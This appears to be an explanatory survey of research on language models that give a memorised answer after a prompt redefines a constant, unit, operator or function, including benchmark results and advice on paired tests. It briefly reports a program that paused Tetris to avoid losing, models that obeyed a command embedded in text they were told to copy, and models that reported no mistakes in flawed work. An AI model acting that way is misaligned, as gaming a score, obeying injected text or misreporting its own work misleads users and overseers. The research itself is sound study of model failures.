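# When language models give the familiar answer instead of the one the task specifies

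## How a model can read an instruction and still give the familiar answer

Language models sometimes give the usual answer to a question even when its wording makes a different answer correct. One test item redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The correct answer is 4, but some models answer 3. The item comes from a collection of similar ones published in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Human checkers who worked through a sample of the collection agreed with every intended answer, so unclear wording does not explain the models' errors.

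The value 462 is the *specification*, meaning the value, definition, rule or condition that the task states or shows and that the answer must respect. The digit 3 is the *familiar answer*, the one that would be right, or most common, in the usual version of the task. An *override* occurs when the model gives the familiar answer although the specification requires another.

### Where the familiar answer comes from

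A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It starts from the prompt, which holds the user's question and any instructions.

Developers train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In ordinary text the digits of π begin with 3 and almost never with 4, and the internal numbers come to reflect this. The result is a *learned prior*, a preference for certain outputs that exists before the prompt has any effect.

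Frequency in the training text can affect a model's accuracy even when the task stays the same. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, report a test of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% for each of the others.

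McKenzie and colleagues argued that a model draws on both its training text and its prompt, and that the larger models of the time relied more heavily on the training text. When performance gets worse as models get larger, this is called *inverse scaling*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation: a wrong answer can be more probable than the right one under the training objective, and a larger, more confident model then picks it consistently.

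The trend was not universal. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that results on six of the collection's eleven tasks improved again in even larger models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the redefinition items on *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4 and stayed roughly level in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) reported that models still used memorised values for redefined constants and units.

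### Adding up the prior and the instruction

Suppose that only two answers are in play, the specified one and the familiar one. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of that ratio, and they are zero when the two answers are equally likely. In the simplest account, prior and instruction add up on this scale:

log-odds of the specified answer = prior log-odds + weight of the instruction

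The prior log-odds describe what the model would output without the instruction. The instruction multiplies the odds by some factor, and its weight is the logarithm of that factor.

This example uses invented numbers. Without the redefinition, a model favours 3 over 4 by 1,000 to 1. The redefinition multiplies the odds of 4 by 200, which leaves 5 to 1 for 3. A model that picks its answer at random, in proportion to the probabilities, then follows the instruction one time in six. An instruction that multiplied the odds of 4 by 5,000 would make them 5 to 1 for 4. In natural logarithms, the log-odds of 4 are −6.9 + 5.3 = −1.6 in the first case and −6.9 + 8.5 = +1.6 in the second. The probability of 4 is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the log-odds, which gives about 0.17 and 0.83.

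In the first case, the instruction has a large effect, but the answer is still usually wrong. If the developer has set the model to always output the most probable token, the answer is always 3, and a user sees no sign that the instruction had any effect. The strength of the prior matters as much as the wording of the instruction. If the prior favored the familiar answer by only 100 to 1, the same instruction, with its factor of 200, would make the correct answer twice as likely as the familiar one.

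Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure this weight by running the prompt with and without the instruction. *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) uses this comparison to define a strong prior as one where removing the task description hardly changes the output. Its proposed remedy scores every candidate token with and without the task description, then adds a multiple of the difference to the scores from the full prompt. In the invented example, adding the difference once multiplies the odds by a second factor of 200 and turns 5 to 1 for 3 into 40 to 1 for 4. Across eleven models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, the method improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task, with a median gain of 40 percentage points. Those models are long out of date, but the result still bears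 on the mechanism because it shows that the instruction had affected the probabilities and the prior had outweighed it.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived the sum from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They fitted a version of the sum to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and its predictions correlated at about 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data held back from the fit. But they fitted it to average behaviour, and the evidence they gave the model was up to 128 examples in the prompt, not a single instruction.

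In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models (whose internal numbers anyone can download) on everyday questions that included a condition the answer had to respect. The condition shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount but did not determine the answer.

Simple addition fits one other recent experiment less well. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one common word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". The model then had to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. But when one more sentence after the instruction used "mouse"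 in its ordinary sense, the model preferred the ordinary word again, even though such sentences had almost no effect without an instruction before them.

If the weights simply added up, a sentence that has little effect alone should also have little effect alongside an instruction. The experiment suggests that an instruction's weight depends partly on the rest of the prompt. It does not refute the formula, though, because a sizeable change in log-odds can barely change a probability near zero.

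### Four things that look like an override

A model that lacks the skill for a task will also give wrong answers, and a blind guess between two options will land on the familiar one half the time. McKenzie and colleagues saw the difference in multiple-choice questions with an added "not". Small models could not handle the format and answered close to chance, while larger ones tended to answer as if the "not" were missing, which is the pattern of an override. Asking a model for the first digit of 462 is an easy way to check that it has the skill the π item requires.

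Sometimes the familiar answer reflects a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. People also interpret instructions in context. Goworek and Dubossarsky give the example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. A sensible listener may conclude that the speaker no longer wants tea, though nobody withdrew the request. Their own test is open to similar doubt, because an instruction about how to *interpret* "letter" does not clearly require anyone to *write* "letter" for a mouse.

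Loose wording causes the same problem in other tests. One task in the 2023 collection asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". A model that continues with "fonder" gets no credit, but McKenzie and colleagues concede that it could be starting a longer sentence that ends in "heavy".

A model may also openly reject the premise, replying that π is not 462 and that its first digit is 3. The user can then see what happened and rephrase the request, whereas an override looks like any other answer. A test that records only the chosen digit counts both replies as the same error, so reading some full replies helps to tell the two failures apart.

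In the last look-alike, the model departs from the specification because a different output would score better or because its own judgment goes against the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead paused the game to avoid losing. Pausing is not a usual way to play Tetris, so the scoring rule, not familiarity, explains the behaviour. With a language model, the best signs are written reasoning that restates the specification and then gives a reason for not following it, or behaviour that disappears when the scoring changes. Neither is conclusive, since written reasoning can leave out what drove the answer.

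### What a sound test needs

To separate these cases, a tester would need at least three versions of the π question. The usual version asks for the first digit of π, and the model should answer 3. The altered version redefines π as 462 and changes as little else as possible. The third version controls for difficulty by giving the value 462 to a made-up symbol, which has no familiar value. If a model answers the usual and made-up versions correctly but still answers 3 on the altered one, it has the skill but did not use it.

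A *paired test* asks both the usual and the altered version of a question and checks whether the answer changes when it should. It also catches the opposite error, *over-application*, where a model applies a special condition that does not hold. For example, a model makes this error if the prompt redefines some other symbol as 462 and the model then gives 4 as the first digit of π. Li and colleagues show that pairing matters for scoring because a model can get every altered question right merely by favouring the cautious option. All ten models in their main test, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored higher on the altered version alone than on the pair.

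Minimal changes are harder to write than they sound. In an earlier set of questions by the same researchers, the two versions of each question differed in length by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs met their later standard. For the new set, they changed a single fact, such as replacing "couch" with "lamp" in a scenario that depends on whether someone can carry the object. The average difference in length fell to a quarter of a word.

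They also tested prompts that state the condition explicitly, with a clause saying that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Extra words might change the answer regardless of their meaning, so a control version had an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's light gray cover. To remove most of the ambiguous items before testing any model, five people judged each version of each scenario. The researchers dropped a scenario if fewer than four judges agreed on the right action or if both actions seemed acceptable, which left 100 of 141 candidates.

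Most systems pick their words partly at random, so a screenshot of one success or one failure is weak evidence of how often either occurs. The invented model that follows the instruction one time in six would still give at least one correct answer in seven tries about 72% of the time. Li and colleagues took seven samples of each version from each model, and ten in the earlier set.

The grading also needs checking. When they told a language model judge the condition, it marked as wrong nearly every correct answer to the version without the condition. Their main test avoids this problem by having models choose between two labelled options, so a simple program can read their answers.

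### Where the idea of shortcut learning came from

Researchers were testing with changed cases before chatbots existed. In machine learning, a *shortcut* is a simple rule that works on typical cases and fails when the case changes. Geirhos and colleagues used the term in 2020 to group failures that researchers had described under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler.

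Most of their examples concern images. One network recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach, because grass had predicted cows well enough in its training pictures. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Animals also do this, as with rats that appeared to tell the colours of a maze apart but were smelling the paint.

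An ordinary test set cannot expose such rules because it comes from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position rather than shape, so it scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when position no longer predicted the answer.

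These networks each learned one task from labelled examples, while a language model gets its task from the prompt. Song and colleagues therefore divide a language model's shortcuts into "instinctive" ones, which come from training, and "acquired" ones, which the model picks up from examples in the prompt. Answering 3 to any question about the first digit of π is an instinctive shortcut. If a prompt showed ten sums that all came to 7, and the model also answered 7 to an eleventh sum with a different total, that shortcut would be acquired.

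## Changed values for constants and units

The item that redefines π as 462 comes from Redefine, a set of 1,244 questions that Xudong Shen submitted to the Inverse Scaling Prize. This public contest offered money for tasks that show inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes. No entry met the criteria for a second or grand prize. Many entries had not shown that the failure would matter in real use.

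### The Redefine task

A Redefine prompt gives the new definition, asks a short question and stops where the answer should begin. The tester then compares the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers, "4" and "3" for the π item, and counts the more probable one as the model's choice. The model doesn't write a reply, so it cannot refuse, and blind guessing would score 50%. Some items redefine things other than constants. In an example from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, the model has to treat 998+109 as text, so the correct first digit is 9. The familiar answer is 1, because the sum is 1,107.

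The models date from 2022 or earlier. In every series, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored at or below chance. These included Chinchilla and PaLM, the two series whose largest models used the most computation in training.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to the stronger priors of larger models, and they explain three other winning tasks the same way. In one, Resisting Correction, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often. The decline was steeper in two model series that had been trained further to be more helpful or to follow instructions better, so such training did not reliably weaken the prior.

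Why the smallest models did so well is less clear. A very small model may choose 4 simply because "462" has just appeared in the prompt. If so, this shortcut happens to give the correct answer, and part of the decline comes from larger models no longer using it. The check for over-application, in which the prompt redefines some other symbol as 462, could show whether small models use this shortcut.

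The decline also did not appear when Michaelov and Bergen later ran Redefine on the eight Pythia models in *Emergent Inabilities?* (2023). These models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and size had no significant effect on accuracy. But the two largest models seemed to get worse as training went on. McKenzie and colleagues saw something similar in Anthropic's larger research models, whose accuracy on Redefine rose during training and then fell.

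### Whether still larger models recover

The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. Results on six tasks turned upward at this size, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling, but Redefine was not one of them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* gives the following accuracies on Redefine for four PaLM models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

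| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| With one solved example, varying by question | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| With one solved example, always the same | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| The same example with its reasoning written out | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

One solved example raised the largest model's accuracy from 44% to 69%, which suggests that it could use many of the new definitions but did not do so without one. An earlier version of the paper reported that accuracy still declined with model size when an example was given, but this was due to an error in the contest's published data. With the corrected data, the trend is flat. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy rose with size, mostly because the smallest model did much worse than it had without written reasoning. The largest gained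 about 6 percentage points.

The paper explains U-shaped scaling by supposing that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they are consistently wrong. Large models can do the real task. For Redefine, the distractor task would be answering with the usual definition. This explanation does not fit the smallest models in the table, since a model that guesses should score 50%, not 71.5%.

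McKenzie and colleagues think the explanation works for some tasks, but that the effect of strong priors is harder to predict. Larger models might learn when to rely on the prompt, or more training might make the familiar answer even more dominant. They also point out that a U-shape need not mean a full recovery. On the task of ending a famous quotation with a different word, PaLM's score fell from 54.6% at the smallest size to 31.0%, then rose to only 40.2%. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored below every GPT-3 model on that task, though it did almost perfectly on two of the other winning tasks.

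In the contest's prompt injection task, the model has to copy a sentence that contains a command without obeying it. Performance first improved with model size, then declined as models became better at following instructions, including the command they were supposed to ignore.

### The 2025 study of constants and units

Redefine consists of simple questions with two answer choices each. Stringli and colleagues made the test harder by adding longer calculations, more extreme values and free-form answers. They changed fifteen constants: π, *e*, the golden ratio φ, √2, the imaginary unit *i*, zero, infinity and eight physical constants, such as the speed of light. They also changed sixteen units, for example by giving a minute 100 seconds or a kilogram 900 grams.

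Most prompts assigned a new number to a constant or unit. For π the number was 4.5, 500 or −10, and the other constants and units followed a similar progression from plausible to absurd. Some prompts about constants instead used what the researchers call swapping, which gave one constant the value of another and left the second unchanged. Examples are "redefine π as φ" and, at the harder level, redefining π as Planck's constant. These prompts didn't state the replacement value, so the model had to recall it.

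The questions had three levels of difficulty:

- The easiest mostly ask for the first non-zero digit of a constant, or for a simple conversion such as the number of seconds in two minutes.
- The middle level needs a short calculation, such as multiplying π by 3.
- The hardest need several steps, such as finding the energy equivalent of 8 grams of mass.

Models answered each question both freely and by choosing from four options. The researchers tried three prompt styles: the plain question, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question with solved examples of other redefinitions. They tested nineteen models released up to early 2025, from the Llama, Mistral, Claude, Command and Titan families.

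Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the nineteen models tested, graded each reply as matching the specified answer, the familiar answer or neither. It then sorted the replies that matched neither into refusals, blanks and ordinary errors. Stringli and colleagues call a reply with the familiar answer "anchored", which corresponds to an override. They also ran every question with the usual values to see whether each model could do the calculation.

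### How a calculation can return to the memorised value

The question about 8 grams shows why several steps are riskier than one. Suppose the prompt redefines the speed of light, *c*, as 10 metres per second, one of the values in the study.

1. The model begins by restating that *c* is now 10 m/s.
2. It converts 8 grams to 0.008 kilograms.
3. It writes down the formula E = mc².
4. It now needs c². The specified value is 10 × 10 = 100, but physics texts very often use 9 × 10¹⁶, the square of the usual speed, at this point.
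5. It multiplies. With 100, the answer is 0.8 joules. With the memorised square, it is about 7.2 × 10¹⁴ joules.

A model that goes wrong at step 4 has acknowledged the new value of *c* and done all of its arithmetic correctly, but it has used the memorised value of c². This does not visibly contradict the first line, which gives *c* rather than c². Memorised values can interfere only once in a question about the first digit of *c*, but here they can interfere wherever the calculation depends on *c*. The model could also skip the calculation by recalling the energy content of a gram of matter. Stringli and colleagues graded final answers, so their figures do not show at which step a model failed.

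One of their harder questions redefines π and asks for the Earth's surface area. The specified answer comes from putting the new π into the formula for a sphere, but giving a symbol a new value does not change the size of the planet, so a person could reasonably answer 510 million square kilometres. The same objection applies to a question about the diagonal of a square after a change to √2. The researchers did not test people on their questions and relied on the full human agreement with Redefine, whose questions are simpler. Some of the overrides at the hardest level may therefore be defensible readings.

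### Results by size, format and prompt

The stronger models rarely gave the familiar answer to easy questions when a constant was assigned a new number. With the most extreme new values, Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no familiar answers in free replies to the first-digit or short-calculation questions. Swapping values between constants led to more familiar answers. After the harder swaps, Titan Large gave the familiar first digit for nine of the fifteen constants.

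The claim that larger models do worse is based mainly on the multi-step questions. The table shows the results for these as counts out of fifteen, converted from the published percentages. All the results come from plain prompts, and the override columns use the most extreme assigned numbers and the harder swaps.

| Model | Correct with usual values (free reply) | Overrides, assigned number (free reply) | Overrides, swap (free reply) | Overrides, swap (multiple choice) |
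|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The samples are small, and if the answers were independent, a gap as wide as that between 3 and 8 out of 15 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The gap between 3 and 14 in multiple choice is far too wide for chance to be a likely explanation. Stringli and colleagues suggest that the options contribute, because one of them is the familiar answer and seeing it may make a model more likely to choose it.

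Across all nineteen models, those that did better on the multi-step questions with the usual values also tended to give the familiar answer more often after a swap. The correlations were between 0.67 and 0.75 with plain prompts. For easier questions with assigned numbers, the correlation was mostly negative, so more capable models tended to give the familiar answer less often.

Prompt style made a moderate difference. On the multi-step questions with the harder swaps, the best and worst styles differed by 16 percentage points for the average model. Solved examples gave the lowest override rate in half of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not generally help with constants. Similarly, switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning reduced overrides only slightly, and only in some conditions.

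### Are larger models worse?

A model can give the familiar answer to a multi-step question only if it can calculate or recall that answer. With the usual values, Llama 8B solved eight of the fifteen questions and Llama 405B solved eleven, so the smaller model had fewer opportunities for an override. As a share of the questions each model solved, overrides in free replies after a swap still increase with model size, from 38% for Llama 8B to 42% for 70B and 73% for 405B. With assigned numbers, the increase is less regular, at 25%, 17% and 36%.

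The same calculation gives 80% for Mistral 7B, 70% for Mixtral and more than 100% for Mistral Large. The last figure exceeds 100% because Mistral Large gave the familiar answer to eleven questions after the swap but had solved only eight with the usual values. Stringli and colleagues treat this as a sign of how strongly the model relies on memory, but with fifteen questions it could also be chance.

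The researchers report that larger models had higher override rates but also gave more correct answers after redefinition. Both rates can rise because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds. The abstract's summary, "Performance degrades with scale", is therefore too strong for these results.

The results for units are weaker still. The paper reports that overrides clearly increase with model size in every format, but its figures for multi-step questions with the two more extreme sets of values are mixed. In free replies to plain prompts, Llama 8B and Llama 405B both had override rates of 12.5% on one set and 25% on the other. Mistral Large had lower rates than Mistral 7B on both sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced no overrides on either set at any level of difficulty, although it was among the best of the nineteen models with the usual values.

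### Refusals and false confidence

Stringli and colleagues also say that false confidence rises with scale. They base this on how often the models refused to answer, and did not measure confidence from the models' probabilities or ask the models how sure they were. Of the free replies to plain prompts that matched neither the specified nor the familiar answer, refusals made up 56% for Llama 8B, 39% for Llama 70B and 1% for Llama 405B. In the Mistral family, refusals fell with size in multiple choice but not in free replies, where the smallest model refused least.

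These percentages describe only the replies that matched neither answer, and they varied widely between conditions. Solved examples almost eliminated refusals in the Llama models, which suggests that many refusals came from uncertainty about whether the request was serious. A model that refuses to treat π as −10 has not followed the specification, but the user can see the failure. The researchers note that refusing might be useful if someone changed a definition to mislead the model.

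Refusals also affect the comparison between model sizes. When Llama 8B had to give the first digit of a constant after one of the harder swaps, it gave the familiar digit in three cases out of fifteen and refused in nine. Its override rate was 20% across all the questions, but 50% across those it tried to answer. With refusals removed, the rates for Llama 70B and 405B were 33% and 27%, so the larger models did better on this easy question. On the multi-step questions, removing refusals does not change the order, and the larger models were more prone to override, with rates of 27% for 8B, 36% for 70B and 57% for 405B.

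### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

The evidence on reasoning models mostly concerns how long they reason, not how large they are. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found little evidence that longer reasoning hurt accuracy on the contest's tasks, and interprets this as suggesting that larger size and longer reasoning lead to different kinds of failure. It does not establish whether larger reasoning models give the familiar answer more often than smaller ones.

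Nobody appears to have published a retest of either set of questions on the models of late 2026. Studies from this year show that larger models can still do worse than smaller ones on tasks other than redefinitions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems where this happens. Models of up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66% on them, and large models averaged 42%. Because these problems were singled out for small models doing better, the gap shows that such problems exist but not that they are typical.

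*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared models from the same family that answer questions about images, and checked whether cases of inverse scaling persisted when both models reasoned step by step. On two perception tests, 17 of 35 and 40 of 95 cases persisted, but on two knowledge tests only 2 of 17 and 1 of 10 did. In these results, reasoning removed most of the disadvantage of size on questions that depended on knowledge, which is closer to the situation in Redefine.

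A July 2026 test comes closer to changed constants. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of worlds with different laws of physics. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The models had to infer the rules, state them precisely and use them to make predictions. Each stage began in a new session with the model's own earlier output, so the altered rules were in its context when it calculated.

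In the most complex world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong but often calculated its size from the ordinary laws. This resembles the example with *c*, where the model states the altered rule but uses the usual relation to calculate a number. The models failed all fifteen trials in that world and passed six of fifteen in each of the other two. When asked to check their work, they reported no mistakes in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. However, the models had to infer the rules, so a failed trial does not always mean that a model fell back on the ordinary laws. The test also did not compare models of different sizes.

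When the answer is a quantity, a model may follow a changed value only partly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models on video clips with a reference measurement in the prompt, such as an object's size or speed. If the reference is made ten times larger, the answer should also grow tenfold, but in four of the models it typically grew only about fivefold. All eight followed the reference least closely on ordinary internet footage. Seven followed it most closely, counting ties, on clips with the background removed, which suggests that models also take a usual scale from familiar surroundings.

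## Changed rules in logic, programming and games

A prompt can also change an operation, such as what a plus sign does, without changing any numbers. The model must then apply the new rule at every step that uses the operation, so a long calculation gives it many chances to revert to the usual rule. Programming languages suit this kind of test because a computer can run a program under the altered rules, which removes most of the doubt about which answer the specification requires.

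### Exchanged functions in Python

In Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays a value on the screen. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps them, so any code that follows must use `print` to get a length. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public code. Above each one, they put a similar line that swapped two of the built-in functions it used. They followed this line with the function's name and a short description of its purpose. They then compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the original code, which ignored the swap, and to a corrected version.

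Every model scored this way preferred the original, incorrect code every time. The models included GPT-3 and OPT, trained mainly on ordinary text, and Codex and CodeGen, specialised for programming. This preference grew with model size in GPT-3 and OPT but stayed mostly flat in CodeGen.

As in the invented example with π, the exchange may have shifted the odds without reversing them. The prior was probably very strong here, because the original functions were public and some models may have been trained on exact copies of them.

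The researchers could not get probabilities from the chat models of early 2023, so they showed those models both programs and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the correct program less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models chose it 10–18% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so confusion alone cannot explain why the models consistently picked the program that looked normal.

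### Addition in base 9 and other altered tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of eleven kinds of task. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is 10. When 35 and 47 are added in base 9, 5 + 7 is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so the last digit is 3 and the 1 is carried. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 83 instead of the familiar 82.

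A model might fail such a question because it does not understand base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler check of the same rule, in which the model has to give the next number. In base 9, the number after 38 is 40. The table gives GPT-4's results on four of the tasks and their checks when it was asked to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, task | Changed rule, check |
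|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out a Python program's result | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must share a number | 100% | 61% | 96% |

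GPT-4 could usually identify the changed rule but often failed to apply it throughout the task. In chess, it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though it always gave the correct starting positions for the knights and bishops.

However, these figures count all wrong answers, so they are not override rates. A model that forgets to carry a digit in base 9 is marked wrong just like one that adds in base 10. The altered tasks may also be harder than the originals, and Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

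The comparison of number bases gives better evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which are both common in computing, but only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88%, so it could do most of the arithmetic with more help.

### What newer models do when + means minus

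Nobody appears to have published results for either of these 2023 tests on the models of late 2026. The closest modern successor is *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They gave eleven models short programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules defining each operation, and asked them to work out the final value of every variable.

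In one condition, the rules swapped the meaning of + with −, * with /, < with >, and "and" with "or", so if *x* is 5 and *y* is 3, *x* + *y* is 2. In another, the operations kept their usual behaviour but were written as letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training text. This serves the same purpose as giving the value 462 to a made-up symbol instead of π.

The researchers first checked that the models could read the formal notation, using multiple-choice questions that matched rules to English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100%. The next table shows accuracy on 162 human-written programs, with the rules in a notation called K.

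| Model | Usual signs | Exchanged signs | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, asked to reason step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |

DeepSeek-Llama 70B could apply the rules to more than half of the programs written in strange symbols, but to almost none of those in which + meant minus. If the model had simply lacked skill, it would have done at least as badly with the strange symbols. Interference from the signs' ordinary meaning explains the gap much better, and the same pattern appears in every row of the table except Gemini's.

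Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, followed exchanged signs almost perfectly, but only in short programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual signs, 49% with new symbols and 26% with exchanged signs.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning hardly helped with the exchanged signs. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised accuracy from 26% to 78% with the usual signs and from 8% to 38% with new symbols, but lowered it from 6% to 2% with the exchanged signs. If a model still treats + as addition, tracing the program more carefully makes it more likely to reach the familiar answer.

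The notation also strongly affected some models. When the researchers wrote the same exchange in a more detailed notation, QwQ 32B's score fell from 71% to 7%. The detailed notation uses + for both the program's operator and ordinary addition, while K marks ordinary integer addition separately. After an exchange, + has two different meanings in the detailed rules, which could confuse a model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because o3-mini scored higher with the detailed notation, at 63% instead of 41%.

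A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), tested smaller open models on an easier task, predicting whether a program runs and, if not, which rule it breaks. On the programs written by people, the median drop in accuracy was 19 percentage points with exchanged signs and 32 with new symbols. The exchange did less damage, which at first seems to contradict the main result.

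The design explains much of this. The programs were divided equally into six groups, one of valid programs and five with different kinds of error. Only division by zero depends directly on a sign whose meaning changed, so a model could ignore the exchange and still get most answers right. The weaker models also struggled with any unfamiliar symbol. Two of the three strongest, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and Ministral 3 14B with written reasoning, lost 20 to 27 points with exchanged signs but only 1 to 10 with new symbols, which agrees with the earlier study.

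*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) still addresses this problem. It uses small invented languages with unfamiliar operator symbols because a model may otherwise rely on what it already knows about a language as well as on the rules supplied.

### Code for a stated library version

Few programmers swap the meanings of `len` and `print`, but many have to work with a particular version of a library, a collection of ready-made code. Version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for tables of data, removed a method called `append`, and years of older code on the internet still use it. If a user specifies pandas 2.0 and the model writes the familiar `append` anyway, the program stops with an error.

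The benchmark GitChameleon tests for this by running code that models write for a stated library version. A failed run does not prove an override, because the model may not have learned what changed in that version, especially if it came out after the model's training. As with base 9, the tester could check by asking the model directly what replaced `append`. If the model correctly answers `concat` but still writes `append` in the program, it failed to apply a change it had learned.

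A model trained mostly on newer code may also make the opposite error, giving the new style to a company that still uses an old version and needs the old style. A test that covers only recent versions would miss this, so a paired test should include the same program for one version before the change and one after.

### Redefined operators in digital logic

Digital circuits work with two values, 0 and 1. In the usual notation, A + B means "A or B", AB means "A and B", and A′ means "not A". Exam questions and hardware manuals sometimes define these symbols differently for a single problem.

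Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, put 30 short questions about logic and circuits to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions fell into five families of traps:

- an operator or component with a new definition
- a hardware term whose meaning depends on how someone builds the circuit
- missing information
- a contradiction
- wording that tempts a model to answer a different question

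For many of the questions, the correct response was to point out the problem. Claude and GPT each scored 90% overall, and Gemini scored 80%. On the questions with new definitions, Claude and GPT each scored 85.7%, and Gemini scored 71.4%.

One of these questions defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. Under that definition:

1. AB becomes A + B.
2. A′B becomes A′ + B.
3. The whole expression is A + B + A′ + B.
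4. Either A or A′ is always 1, so the answer is 1.

Under the usual rules, AB + A′B simplifies to B, a standard textbook result. GPT and Gemini answered B, while Claude applied the task's definition. The two answers differ only when B is 0, so testing only with B set to 1 would not reveal the error.

The researchers describe AB = A + B as a definition, but a reader could also take it as an equation about two particular values. "A and B" equals "A or B" only when A and B are the same, so under that reading B is a correct simplification. This case counts as an override only if the prompt clearly presented the line as a new meaning for the notation.

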